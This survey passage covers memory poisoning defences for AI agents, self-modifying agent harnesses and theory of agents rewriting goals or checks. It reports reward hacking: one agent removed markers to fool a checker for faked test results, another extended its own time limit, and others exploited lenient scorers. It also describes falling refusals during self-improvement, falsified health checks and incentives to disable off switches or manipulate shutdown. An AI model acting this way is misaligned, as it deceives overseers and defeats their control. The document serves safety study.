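Provenance labels record where each entry came from, so the agent can give less weight to a web page than to the agent's owner. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), injected instructions succeeded about 80% of the time without such labels and never with them, even when the memory held fifteen poisoned entries. When attackers could forge the label, the injections succeeded 30% of the time. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) explains that the label should depend on an entry's source and not on its wording, because a false entry can get a high trust score if its tone is confident.

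Karunanidhi's results show how hard it is to choose how much a trust label should count in ranking. The system ranked entries by adding a score for similarity to the question and a score for trust. At the original setting, trust could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but the false statements gained 0.32 by echoing the question's wording, so the labels made no detectable difference. At a higher setting, an untrusted entry lost 0.245 points, while a perfect match could earn only 0.45 for similarity. Accuracy recovered to 70% in a test where most untrusted entries were harmless and the answers came from trusted ones. When the answers came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded all of them for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. This would seriously harm a server agent, because its most useful facts come from tool output. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many places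 untrusted entries can take up in the results, but has not built this.

Labels can also get lost when an agent paraphrases a text. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points to evidence that harmful influence survives paraphrasing, so a summary needs to inherit the label of its source. Labels of origin also offer little protection from the agent itself. The backup line would rank as trustworthy because it came from the agent's own successful test, and so would a line that a misaligned agent wrote to excuse itself from a check.

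Defences have drawbacks even when nobody attacks. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four of them on ordinary conversations. None had a detectable effect on accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Together they added 4.5% to the number of tokens the model processed. One defence, which used a model to judge each memory as the agent retrieved it, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. In an audit of 50 withheld memories, two deserved to be withheld and 26 were relevant to the question. Withholding the relevant memories turned a right answer into a wrong one in three of those 26 cases. A missing warning could do more harm if the agent were about to delete files. The study can't show what drawbacks labels have, because its conversations carried no information about origin and the label check never blocked anything.

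### Reviewing changes and going back

A version history lets an owner see when each line appeared and restore an earlier copy. But old versions must stay out of the prompt. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with a cancelled policy and its replacement. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the cancelled one higher, though one did so only after a change to its settings. Agents then chose the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. These systems had marked the old policy as cancelled, but the agent received only the policy's text. Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks for the mark each time the agent reads from memory, and it worked wherever the memory system made the mark visible.

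A reviewer also needs to see the evidence behind a changed line. "Backups are verified" looks fine until the reviewer sees the record showing that it rests on a single test. Wang and colleagues note that an owner can check a false fact against outside records, such as a payment history, but that no such record exists for checking a false entry about whom the owner trusts.

Little evidence exists on how well rollback works. Deng and colleagues propose, but did not test, regular checkpoints that would let the agent verify its memory and roll it back when something looks wrong. SeClaw combines memory audits with snapshots, and Niu and colleagues found that this lowered the success rate of memory attacks by only about one percentage point. One likely reason is that the agent often writes the bad entry itself in the normal way, so the file shows no sign of tampering. Their test measured prevention,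 not how well an owner could recover after finding a bad entry. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) lists recovery among the questions that research has barely touched. Of the 19 representative studies it compares, two deal mainly with stored state.

For the firm with the damaged archives, restoring the 28 February versions of the files would remove the bad line, the faulty skill and the misleading notes. It would also remove everything useful the agent had learned since, unless someone sorted through the changes one by one, and it would not recover any of the lost archives. If the owner had scheduled test restores outside the agent's reach, one would have failed soon after the disk did, whatever MEMORY.md contained.

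## Agents that rewrite their own program

The harness is a set of files too, and an agent with a shell can often edit them. Adding a line to MEMORY.md changes what the model reads, while editing the harness can change which tools the agent has, how many times it tries a task and what it records. Both are forms of self-modification, in which an agent changes its own instructions, code, goals or weights.

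Since 2024, researchers have built agents that improve their own harness by trial and error, and some of these agents have more than doubled their test scores. But an agent that keeps every edit that raises its score can also keep edits that exploit flaws in the test, and it can lose safe behaviour that the test doesn't measure.

### The loop and its fixed parts

The loop starts with a working harness and a set of test tasks. A model reads the logs of earlier attempts and proposes an edit. The agent applies the edit to a copy of its own code, the copy attempts the tasks in a sandbox, and a grading program scores it. A copy that scores well enough is kept and may write the next edit. Editing a harness is a programming job, so an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at improving itself.

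Designers prevent the agent from changing some parts of the system, usually the model's weights, the tests, the sandbox and the rule that decides which versions survive. If the agent could edit the tests, for example, it could give itself a perfect score.

### From proof to testing

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest version of this idea, a theoretical design called the Gödel machine. It searches for proofs about its own code and rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it is likely to meet its goals. The proof must compare switching now with keeping the current code, which might find a better rewrite later. Each rewrite therefore increases expected utility, provided the machine's formal description of itself and its surroundings is correct.

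According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build such a system before capable language-model agents arrived, and later systems replaced the proof with tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a simple edit that gives a coding agent a new testing tool. The tool may help one agent and confuse another, depending on how the model was trained, and nobody can prove in advance which it will do.

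Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, dropped the proof and let a language model decide what to change. An ordinary learning system has a fixed procedure, I, that uses a score, r, to update the program π with which the system does its tasks. The new program is π′ = I(π, r). In Gödel Agent, the procedure also rewrites itself:

(π′, I′) = I(π, I, r, g)

Here g is the goal, stated in words. The model reads the agent's code, replaces parts of it, measures the result and starts the next round with the new procedure. No separate rule rejects a change that lowers the score, so the model also decides whether to keep such a change.

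Gödel Agent changes its own code in the memory of the running process. On a server, an administrator who compared the program files with an earlier copy would miss such a change, and a restart would undo it unless the agent had also saved it to disk.

When restricted to GPT-3.5, Gödel Agent scored 64.2% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The best competitor, which had a fixed improvement procedure, scored 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Gödel Agent scored 34.9% and the competitor 34.6%. An unrestricted version of Gödel Agent scored 90.6% on MGSM, but that score can't show how much the rewriting helped, because this version could use models other than GPT-3.5.

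The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change to its code on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. Following a fixed prompt, a model reviews the parent's test logs and proposes one new feature, which the parent adds to a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Keeping lower-scoring copies helped, because the best agent's ancestors included two of them.

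In runs of 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These results date from 2025 and used models that are now old. The edits resembled ordinary engineering. For example, one edit let a descendant replace a single string in a file, where the first agent had to overwrite the whole file. Later versions attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt.

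Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with the original agent making every edit, and progress soon levelled off. When they instead removed the archive, a single bad edit made later improvements harder. The evolved harness also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with it and 19.0% with the original harness.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later designs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a version of the agent by all its descendants, since a version that programs well may still be a poor starting point for further edits. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task, so it is the closest of these systems to an agent that edits itself on a working server.

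### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the prompt used to propose its improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that part editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which carries out tasks, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

On Polyglot, this raised the score from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the earlier system. Hyperagents also improved at jobs other than programming. Accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer. The first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and a version that accepted almost every paper was right about half the time, so the rise from 0% overstates the improvement. The score for designing the reward from which a simulated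 robot learns to move rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward.

To test whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements in general, the team moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped them from changing further. Within 50 rounds, the median gain in grading accuracy was 62 percentage points with a transferred meta agent and zero with the original one. The transferred meta agents had earlier given themselves a memory and a record of past scores without being asked.

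The advantage shrank when the original agent could improve itself for longer. After 200 rounds, the original agent reached 61%, compared with 64% for agents that started with the transferred improvements, and the difference was not statistically significant. The transfer may have provided mainly a head start. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating progress.

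Extra computation may explain part of the gains, since an evolved hyperagent can call the model more often than its ancestor did. In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) calls for comparisons at equal budgets, because without the right measurements nobody can tell whether a gain came from self-evolution.

The Infinity Machine, which Ganesan (2026) applied to research problems in October, has the most explicit boundary between what the agent may change and what it may not. Its "genome" contains everything the agent may change, including prompts, tools, skills and the meta agent's procedure. Its "kernel" contains everything that could let the agent alter its own grade, such as the scorers, the hidden tests and the spending limits. The kernel rejects an edit that touches its own files, lowers either of two test scores by more than 0.03, or raises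 the cost above 1.5 times that of the current version. It holds any gain above 0.3 for a person to review, since such a large gain may not be real.

These limits compare each edit only with the version before it. Three accepted edits in a row could still multiply the cost by almost 3.4, and a series of small losses could also add up. Comparing each edit with the original version would catch both.

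The system improved on published results for four open problems in quantum information, but self-modification did not contribute to these improvements. The kernel tested only one update that the system wrote for itself, which consisted of four short lessons from earlier runs. The update raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944, left the other at 1.000 and doubled the cost, so the kernel rejected it. Ganesan made the most important changes to the harness by hand, and says there is not yet evidence that the system improves itself on these problems.

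| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed | When a new version survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent (2024) | Its task program and its rewriting procedure | Model weights, scoring function | When the model decides to keep it |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its tools, prompts and workflow | Model weights, tests, sandbox, selection rule, the prompt that proposes edits | When it runs and can still edit code |
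| Hyperagents (March 2026) | The task agent and the meta agent | Model weights, tests, sandbox, selection rule in the main experiments | When it runs |
| Infinity Machine (October 2026) | Prompts, tools, skills, notes and the meta agent's procedure | Model weights, scorers, hidden tests, sandbox, acceptance rules | When it passes checks on files, scores and cost |

### Edits that fooled the test

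The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a separate experiment to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its prompt grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as plain text without running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none of them.

To detect this, the harness put markers in its record of every real tool call. A hidden checker then looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only be imitations. The experiment ran for 150 rounds and scored each version from 0 to 2 on three SWE-bench tasks. One version reached 1.67 legitimately. Another got a perfect 2 after only two edits because it had stopped recording the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker found nothing even though the underlying fault remained.

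A comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a more structured format, so the model may not have been trying to evade the checker. The search would have favoured the edit whatever the model intended. Zhang and colleagues saw such tricks more often when the agent could read the checker's code. Hiding the code did not prevent this one, because the checker relied on a log that the agent could edit.

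In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported on its AI Scientist, an agent that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the agent tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. It could do so because the limit was in code it could edit.

The agents in the Infinity Machine exploited lenient scorers four times while working on solutions, usually within a single round. One task was to build the smallest possible neural network that could add two ten-digit numbers. One session produced an honest design with five parameters. In the next session, the agent claimed to need only one, but it had moved the other four numbers into the surrounding code, where the scorer did not count them. In another task, the scorer gave partial credit for unfinished answers, and an unconfirmed result outscored a confirmed one.

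The other two cases came from a search for planets that looked for transits, the dips in a star's light when a planet passes in front of it. Agents first submitted "transits" that dimmed the star by 500% to 1,200%, although a planet cannot block more than 100% of a star's light. After Ganesan tightened the rules, an agent noticed that the new scorer did not limit credit for events seen once or twice, and submitted 279 of them.

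On the main set of problems, 39 of 104 runs beat their starting solution. Eight of those 39 improved at least partly because of errors in the scorer, which Ganesan later corrected. The agents had described two of the four tricks in their own notes, so reading the notes was an easy way to find those two. Ganesan saw no attempts to read the hidden tests or escape the sandbox, but did not search the records systematically.

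No outsider manipulated any of these agents. Removing the markers is the clearest sign of misaligned behaviour, because it broke an explicit instruction. The one-parameter network looks more like the result of a badly written rule, especially since the agents pointed out the loophole when asked about risks.

### Loss of safety during self-improvement

An agent can also become less safe while its work improves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this problem, which they call misevolution, in several systems that learn from their own experience.

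SE-Agent kept its model and harness fixed but added lessons to its prompt, which it wrote from programming tasks based on ordinary bug reports. With the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious software before it had any lessons and 54.4% after three rounds of learning. The share of requests that produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Shao and colleagues only compared prompts with and without the lessons, so some of the drop in refusals may come from having any extra programming text in the prompt.

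AFlow, which rewrites the sequence of steps an agent follows, is closer to an agent that edits its own harness. After 20 rounds of optimisation on harmless programming problems, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final program looked harmless, since it only asked the model for three separate solutions and then had it pick one. But the model tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request was often the most harmful.

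Agents that built tools for themselves often built unsafe ones. In one test, an agent wrote a tool to unpack archive files and later used it on an archive that might contain a malicious file path, one that leads outside the intended folder. Across 25 such pairs of tasks and eight models, the agent behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The test did not include agents that wrote a new tool each time for comparison, so this figure does not measure a decline in safety.

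Some systems retrain the model itself, which an agent on a rented server usually cannot do. SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practising on tasks based on its own failures, became less safe in most of the risk categories tested. It had earlier refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, and it stopped doing either. (SEAgent and SE-Agent are unrelated systems.)

Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. Models that trained on tasks they had written themselves became gradually less safe over the course of 200 steps. A customer service agent with a growing memory behaved well for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety fell sharply. An owner who checks such an agent once a month could miss the change for weeks.

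Simple remedies helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its lessons as reference material and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety reminder to AFlow's picking step raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. The models in these experiments are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

### Why the score missed it

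AFlow's search measured only how well the agent solved programming problems, so it could not reject an edit for reducing refusals. Any property that a search doesn't measure can change in the same way.

The search will select against a safe practice if it takes extra time or money. Suppose an owner lets the backup agent improve its harness and scores each version by how many nightly jobs it finishes on time. Restoring a file to test the backup takes several minutes, so a version that skips this step finishes more jobs and scores higher. If one edit happened to leave out the check, the search would keep that edit, even if no model had proposed removing the check as a goal.

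Rare harm is hard to detect even when the test measures it. If a new version deletes the wrong file in one task out of 1,000, there is a 95% chance (0.999 to the power of 50) that this won't happen during a 50-task test. The owner would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. The Darwin Gödel Machine tested most of its versions on 60 tasks or fewer.

Hidden tests prevent an agent from memorising the answers, but they usually measure success the same way the scorer does. A hidden set of programming problems would not have revealed AFlow's loss of refusals. Adding safety to the score helps only if the agent can't tamper with the measurement. In the experiment with the markers, the score was meant to measure honest tool reports, but the agent got a perfect score without fixing the fault.

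The score can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent being tested. In one Infinity Machine run, an agent wrote the scorer for a search for a smaller sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. It reversed the ends of the scale, so a network with 179 comparisons would have beaten the record of 180 but received a lower score. The kernel's validation, an adversarial audit and an independent check of the result all missed the error because they tested whether the scorer accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked better networks higher.

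A safety requirement works better as a separate condition than as part of the score, because then extra speed cannot make up for a missing backup check. Shao and colleagues recommend running a safety test on every changed component before it goes live, recording all self-modifications in a log that nobody can alter, and keeping a tested way to restore an earlier version. An agent that edits the harness it is running on has none of these protections unless its owner sets them up, and it may not have a copy to test the edit on first.

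## When an agent has reason to change itself or its checks

In most of the self-improving systems above, a rule outside the agent determined which edits were kept. An agent that administers its own machine makes that choice itself, and it can often edit the checks on its work as easily as its own program. Theorists have studied when such an agent would have a reason to make a harmful change. They mostly use idealised agents, which take whichever action scores highest by some formula, and the results depend heavily on the formula. Under some formulas the agent has reason to rewrite its own goal, while under others it has reason to keep the goal but falsify the readings that show whether the goal is being met.

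### A fault and three responses

Suppose an agent maintains the server of an online shop. Every hour a health check, a small program on the same machine, sends the shop test requests and reports the fraction that succeed. The owner has told the agent to keep this reading as high as possible. A fault has now cut it to 0.4.

The agent can repair the fault. The repair takes the shop offline for two hours and then brings the reading to 1. The agent can instead replace its goal with one that gives every situation a perfect score. Or it can spend an hour editing the health check so that every later reading is 1, although the shop still fails most requests.

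In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that an intelligent system would avoid changing its goal, because a goal is more likely to be met if the system's future self still pursues it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument and looked for cases where it fails.

In their model, the agent takes an action at each step and then receives an observation. A policy is the rule that picks each action from everything that has happened so far. Every action has two parts:

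a = (b, π′)

Here b is an ordinary act, such as restarting a database, and π′ is the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that doesn't modify itself picks its current policy, π, every time. In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function, u′, which determines its policy.

A utility function scores each step from 0 to 1. In the shop, the current utility function, u, is the health check's reading. The agent multiplies the score n steps away by γⁿ, where γ is a number below 1 called the discount factor, then adds up the results for all future steps. If γ is 0.9, a perfect score in every hour from now on adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

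### Three ways to value an edit

Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas for the value, Q, of an action:

- Hedonistic: Q = E[u′(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π′)]

The history h′ includes the next observation, and E averages over the observations the agent thinks possible. V is the value of all later steps, which the agent calculates in the same way, assuming that the policy in the brackets will act. The hedonistic formula scores each later step with the utility function the agent will have by then, while the other two use its current one throughout.

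For the shop, with γ at 0.9, the formulas give these values:

| Plan | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic | Value of the shop's actual service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault and keep the goal | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Start the repair and replace the goal | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit the health check and keep the goal | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 4 |

Making the repair earns nothing for two hours and a perfect score after that, for a total of 0.9² × 10, or 8.1. A hedonistic agent can do better by replacing its goal with one that gives a perfect score even to the hours when the shop is offline. Everitt and colleagues proved that no plan scores higher under the hedonistic formula. They warn that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, can have an incentive to replace their goal in this way if they are built to maximise the reward of each moment.

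An ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will finish the repair whatever it does to itself, so it assigns a value of 8.1 to both keeping and replacing the goal. It has no reason to prefer either, though it might accidentally overwrite the goal while tidying up files.

A realistic agent predicts what it would do after changing its goal, and judges the result by its current goal. With the new goal, it would have no reason to finish the repair. If it stopped halfway, the shop would stay offline, and the plan would be worth 0 by the current goal.

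### Why the realistic agent keeps its goal

In their main theorem, Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every later policy it might adopt will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so that bad response lowers the expected value of switching. Keeping the current policy has a higher expected value, so an optimal agent keeps it. The same reasoning applies at the next step.

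The theorem still allows harmless edits, such as one that makes the program faster without changing what it does. The utility function also doesn't need a penalty for self-modification. Such a penalty would be hard to write without also discouraging useful edits.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must always find the best action and know how each action will change it. Neither its utility nor its expectations about what it will observe may depend on the edits themselves. The condition on expectations often fails on a real server, where an edit to the harness can cut off the agent's observations. The theorem also covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, not changes made by anyone else, so it gives no protection against prompt injection. The model makes one cautious assumption, which is that the agent can make any change to itself at any time.

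A realistic agent also protects a goal that its owner got wrong. If the shop's owner decides that low running costs matter more than a perfect reading, the agent will judge the new goal by the old one, so it will have reason to resist the change.

### The health check and the delusion box

Editing the health check earns 0.4 in the first hour and a perfect score after that, for a total of 0.4 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.4. This is higher than the score for the honest repair under all three formulas. The realistic agent keeps its goal of a high reading and meets it by falsifying the reading, while the shop still fails six requests in ten. Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that their theorem shows the agent won't change its utility function, but doesn't show that it won't tamper with the observations that feed into it.

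Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already studied agents that can tamper with their observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world that runs each observation through a program before the agent receives it. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite it. The edited health check is a delusion box that alters only one number.

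Ring and Orseau argue that an agent which maximises reward will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the reward, from 0 to 1, that the agent expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than Pr + (1 − P), because the agent might earn a perfect reward in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects more reward without using the box needs stronger evidence that the box exists before it uses it. The threshold is 62.5% if r is 0.4 and about 83% if r is 0.8.

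Ring and Orseau came to the same conclusion about an agent with a specific goal and about one that tries to predict its observations. The predicting agent can program the box to show something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has reason to avoid constant use of the box, because it learns nothing new about the world from observations it wrote itself. According to Ring and Orseau, proof doesn't solve the problem either, because even Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could use the box.

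They then let the environment change the agent's code as well. Under some simplifying conditions, the best behaviour for a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. Once the agent can produce perfect rewards for itself, it can lose them only if something alters or removes the agent.

One remedy is to score the state of the world instead of the observation. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues for utility functions that the agent calculates from its model of the world. Such a maintenance agent would know that its edit had left the shop at 0.4, and would value the edit at 4 and the repair at 8.1. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the remedy requires an accurate model, but adds that an agent with a bad model will fail seriously in much simpler ways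 anyway. There is also a risk for an agent with a memory file. If it edits the health check to silence a false alarm and doesn't record the edit, a later session may take the reading as true.

### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption that a realistic agent always finds the best action. Their agent starts with a plan that may fall short of the best achievable total by up to a small amount, ε. After n steps in which it could modify itself, the value it can expect to lose from then on may be as high as:

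min(ε/γⁿ, 1/(1 − γ))

The loss can grow because discounting gives distant failures little weight. A loss of size δ that begins n steps from now lowers today's discounted total by only γⁿδ. If that is less than ε, the agent may adopt a policy that will cause the loss.

If ε is 0.01 and the shop's γ is 0.9, the possible loss is about 1 after 44 hours. After 66 hours it reaches 10, which is all the achievable value. An agent that couldn't modify itself and stayed within 0.01 of the best plan in every situation would never lose more than 0.01.

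Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a wrong idea of the goal, the world or the importance of the future. The losses from these errors do not grow over time, though they can be large from the start.

| Error | Largest possible loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice of actions, by up to ε in total value | min(ε/γⁿ, 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at first, all 10 after 66 hours |
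| Wrong utility function, by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 out of 10 |
| Wrong beliefs, with probabilities off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 out of 10 |
| Too much discounting, γ where γ* is right | About (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γᵏ = ½ | 87 out of 100, if γ* is 0.99 |

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes close to the growing bound, but they do not predict that real agents will. They also assumed that nobody corrects the agent. If the shop's owner restored the original policy every 24 hours, and the restored policy was again accurate to within 0.01, the possible loss would stay below about 0.13.

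Self-modification can also raise an agent's score now while leaving it less able to learn from the data it has. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this a "utility-learning tension" in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Their simplest example is a program that separates two groups of points with a curve. Each edit allows a more complicated curve, which fits the known points at least as well as before. With no limit on such edits, the program can eventually fit any set of points, including random ones, so a good fit no longer shows that it will be right about new points.

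They measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a family of programs can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. They prove that a learner can guarantee good results from a limited number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all programs that the agent's edits could ever lead to has a finite VC dimension.

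The paper proposes two tests for every edit. The new version must stay within a preset limit on flexibility. It must also cut the error rate on separate test data by at least 2e + τ, where e is the largest likely measurement error and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The old and new error rates could each be off by e, so a measured gain of 2e + τ guarantees a real gain of at least τ. Requiring a minimum gain also limits the number of edits. If the error rate starts at 30%, can't go below 10%, and must fall by two percentage points each time, the agent can make at most ten edits.

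The guarantee requires independent examples from a source that does not change, but a server's faults change with every software update. Wang, Dorchen and Jin also say that nobody yet has a practical way to calculate the limit for an agent that changes several parts of itself at once. The tests must also be out of the agent's reach.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

An owner can look for such incentives without calculating any values. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which have a node D for the agent's decision, a node U for its utility, and nodes for other variables. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second.

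An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it could change its expected utility by influencing X, even if its decision had no other new effect. Formally, let d be a possible decision, and let U(X_d) be the utility if X took the value it would have under d while everything else followed from the agent's actual choice. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent has observed:

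E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows from D through X to U. In the case of the shop, the decision affects the health check's reading, which is the utility, so the path is there. It would also be there for several other parts of the agent's hosting environment:

| Variable | Path from decision to utility | Useful influence | Harmful influence |
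|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Decision → log → owner's rating → utility | Recording a repair accurately | Deleting a failed repair |
| Credentials | Decision → valid key → access to the model → later work → utility | Renewing a key before it expires | Hiding a copy that the owner can't revoke |
| Off switch | Decision → working switch → time in operation → utility | Preventing an accidental shutdown | Disabling the switch |

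The diagram can't distinguish the useful influence from the harmful one. A path shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is or whether it exists, which depends on the numbers. The owner also has to draw the diagram correctly. Suppose the owner stops rating the agent by its log and instead rates it by test restores of the backups. The log now seems to have no effect on utility. But if the owner still reads the log when deciding whether to shut the agent down, there is a path from the log through the shutdown decision to all the agent's later work.

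An owner can break a path at either end. Revoking the agent's permission to edit the health check removes the arrow from the decision to the reading. Scoring the shop with test requests from another machine removes the arrow from the local reading to the utility. *Agent Incentives* illustrates the second approach with a system that recommends posts. A system rewarded for actual clicks has an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more. The proposed redesign instead rewards the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, so changing those opinions does not increase the system's reward.

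### Removing the reason to resist shutdown

An off switch is harder to deal with, because shutting an agent down affects everything it would have done afterwards. Everitt and colleagues mention resistance to correction as a weakness of realistic agents, and cite earlier work on how to avoid it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its creators' attempts to correct it, avoids deceiving them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports the damage.

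The paper "Corrigibility" makes the problem precise by listing five properties that the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button should have. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no reason to prevent a press and no reason to cause one. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. If nobody presses the button, it should do its normal job.

The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will manipulate people if this payoff is too low or too high. Suppose the shop agent's normal work is worth 8.1 and there is a 50% chance that the owner will press the button. The agent could hide a warning, which would reduce the value of its normal work to 8 but cut the chance of a press to 10%. If the payoff for shutting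 down is 4, the expected value of behaving honestly is 0.5 × 8.1 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.05, while that of hiding the warning is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6.

If the payoff for being switched off is 12, the agent gains by alarming the owner instead. With the same effort, it could raise the chance of being switched off to 90%, which is worth 11.6, compared with 10.05 for behaving honestly. It might do deliberate damage to bring this about. With these numbers, the agent stays honest only if the payoff is between 7.875 and 8.125, and this range narrows as manipulation takes less effort.

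Setting the payoff for shutting down equal to the value of normal work makes the agent indifferent to the shutdown button. Armstrong proposed this approach in *Utility indifference* (2010) for an AI whose overseer has a finger on a detonator. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues found no design with all five properties. They also argue against simply adding a penalty for deception, because the agent would still gain from misleading people in ways the penalty's definition missed.

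In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that designers can keep such an AI from manipulating people into shutting it down. This design would be awkward for a maintenance agent that should run for months.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from repeated interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The robot then has more reason to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to put the outside work first. A robot that could reach its off button might learn to disable the button.

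Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy, not as an event in its surroundings. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it updates its estimates. After an action that earns reward r, two standard methods move their estimate of that action's value towards these targets:

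- Q-learning: r + γ × the value of the best next action
- Sarsa: r + γ × the value of the next action actually taken

If someone interrupts the agent, its next action may be a forced stop, which lowers Sarsa's estimate of the previous action's value but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

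Their result assumes that the designers chose the right rewards. It also requires the agent to keep exploring, so the button must sometimes fail, with its chance of working rising towards 100% over time. That would be a serious drawback in an emergency switch. The result doesn't directly cover a language model with fixed weights, but such an agent could acquire the same bias through its memory. For example, a note that "restarts during backups cause failures" might lead later sessions to postpone every restart.

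### How far the theorems apply to language models

A language model does not calculate any of these formulas. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward, but the trained model will not necessarily pursue reward or any other fixed quantity in a new situation. Its apparent goal can change with the prompt, and part of an OpenClaw agent's goal is written in a text file.

This objection is sound, but it weakens the reassuring theorem at least as much as the worrying ones. The realistic agent protects its goal because it predicts the effects of every edit and judges them by its current utility function. A language model that doesn't do this may overwrite its goal by accident, like the ignorant agent.

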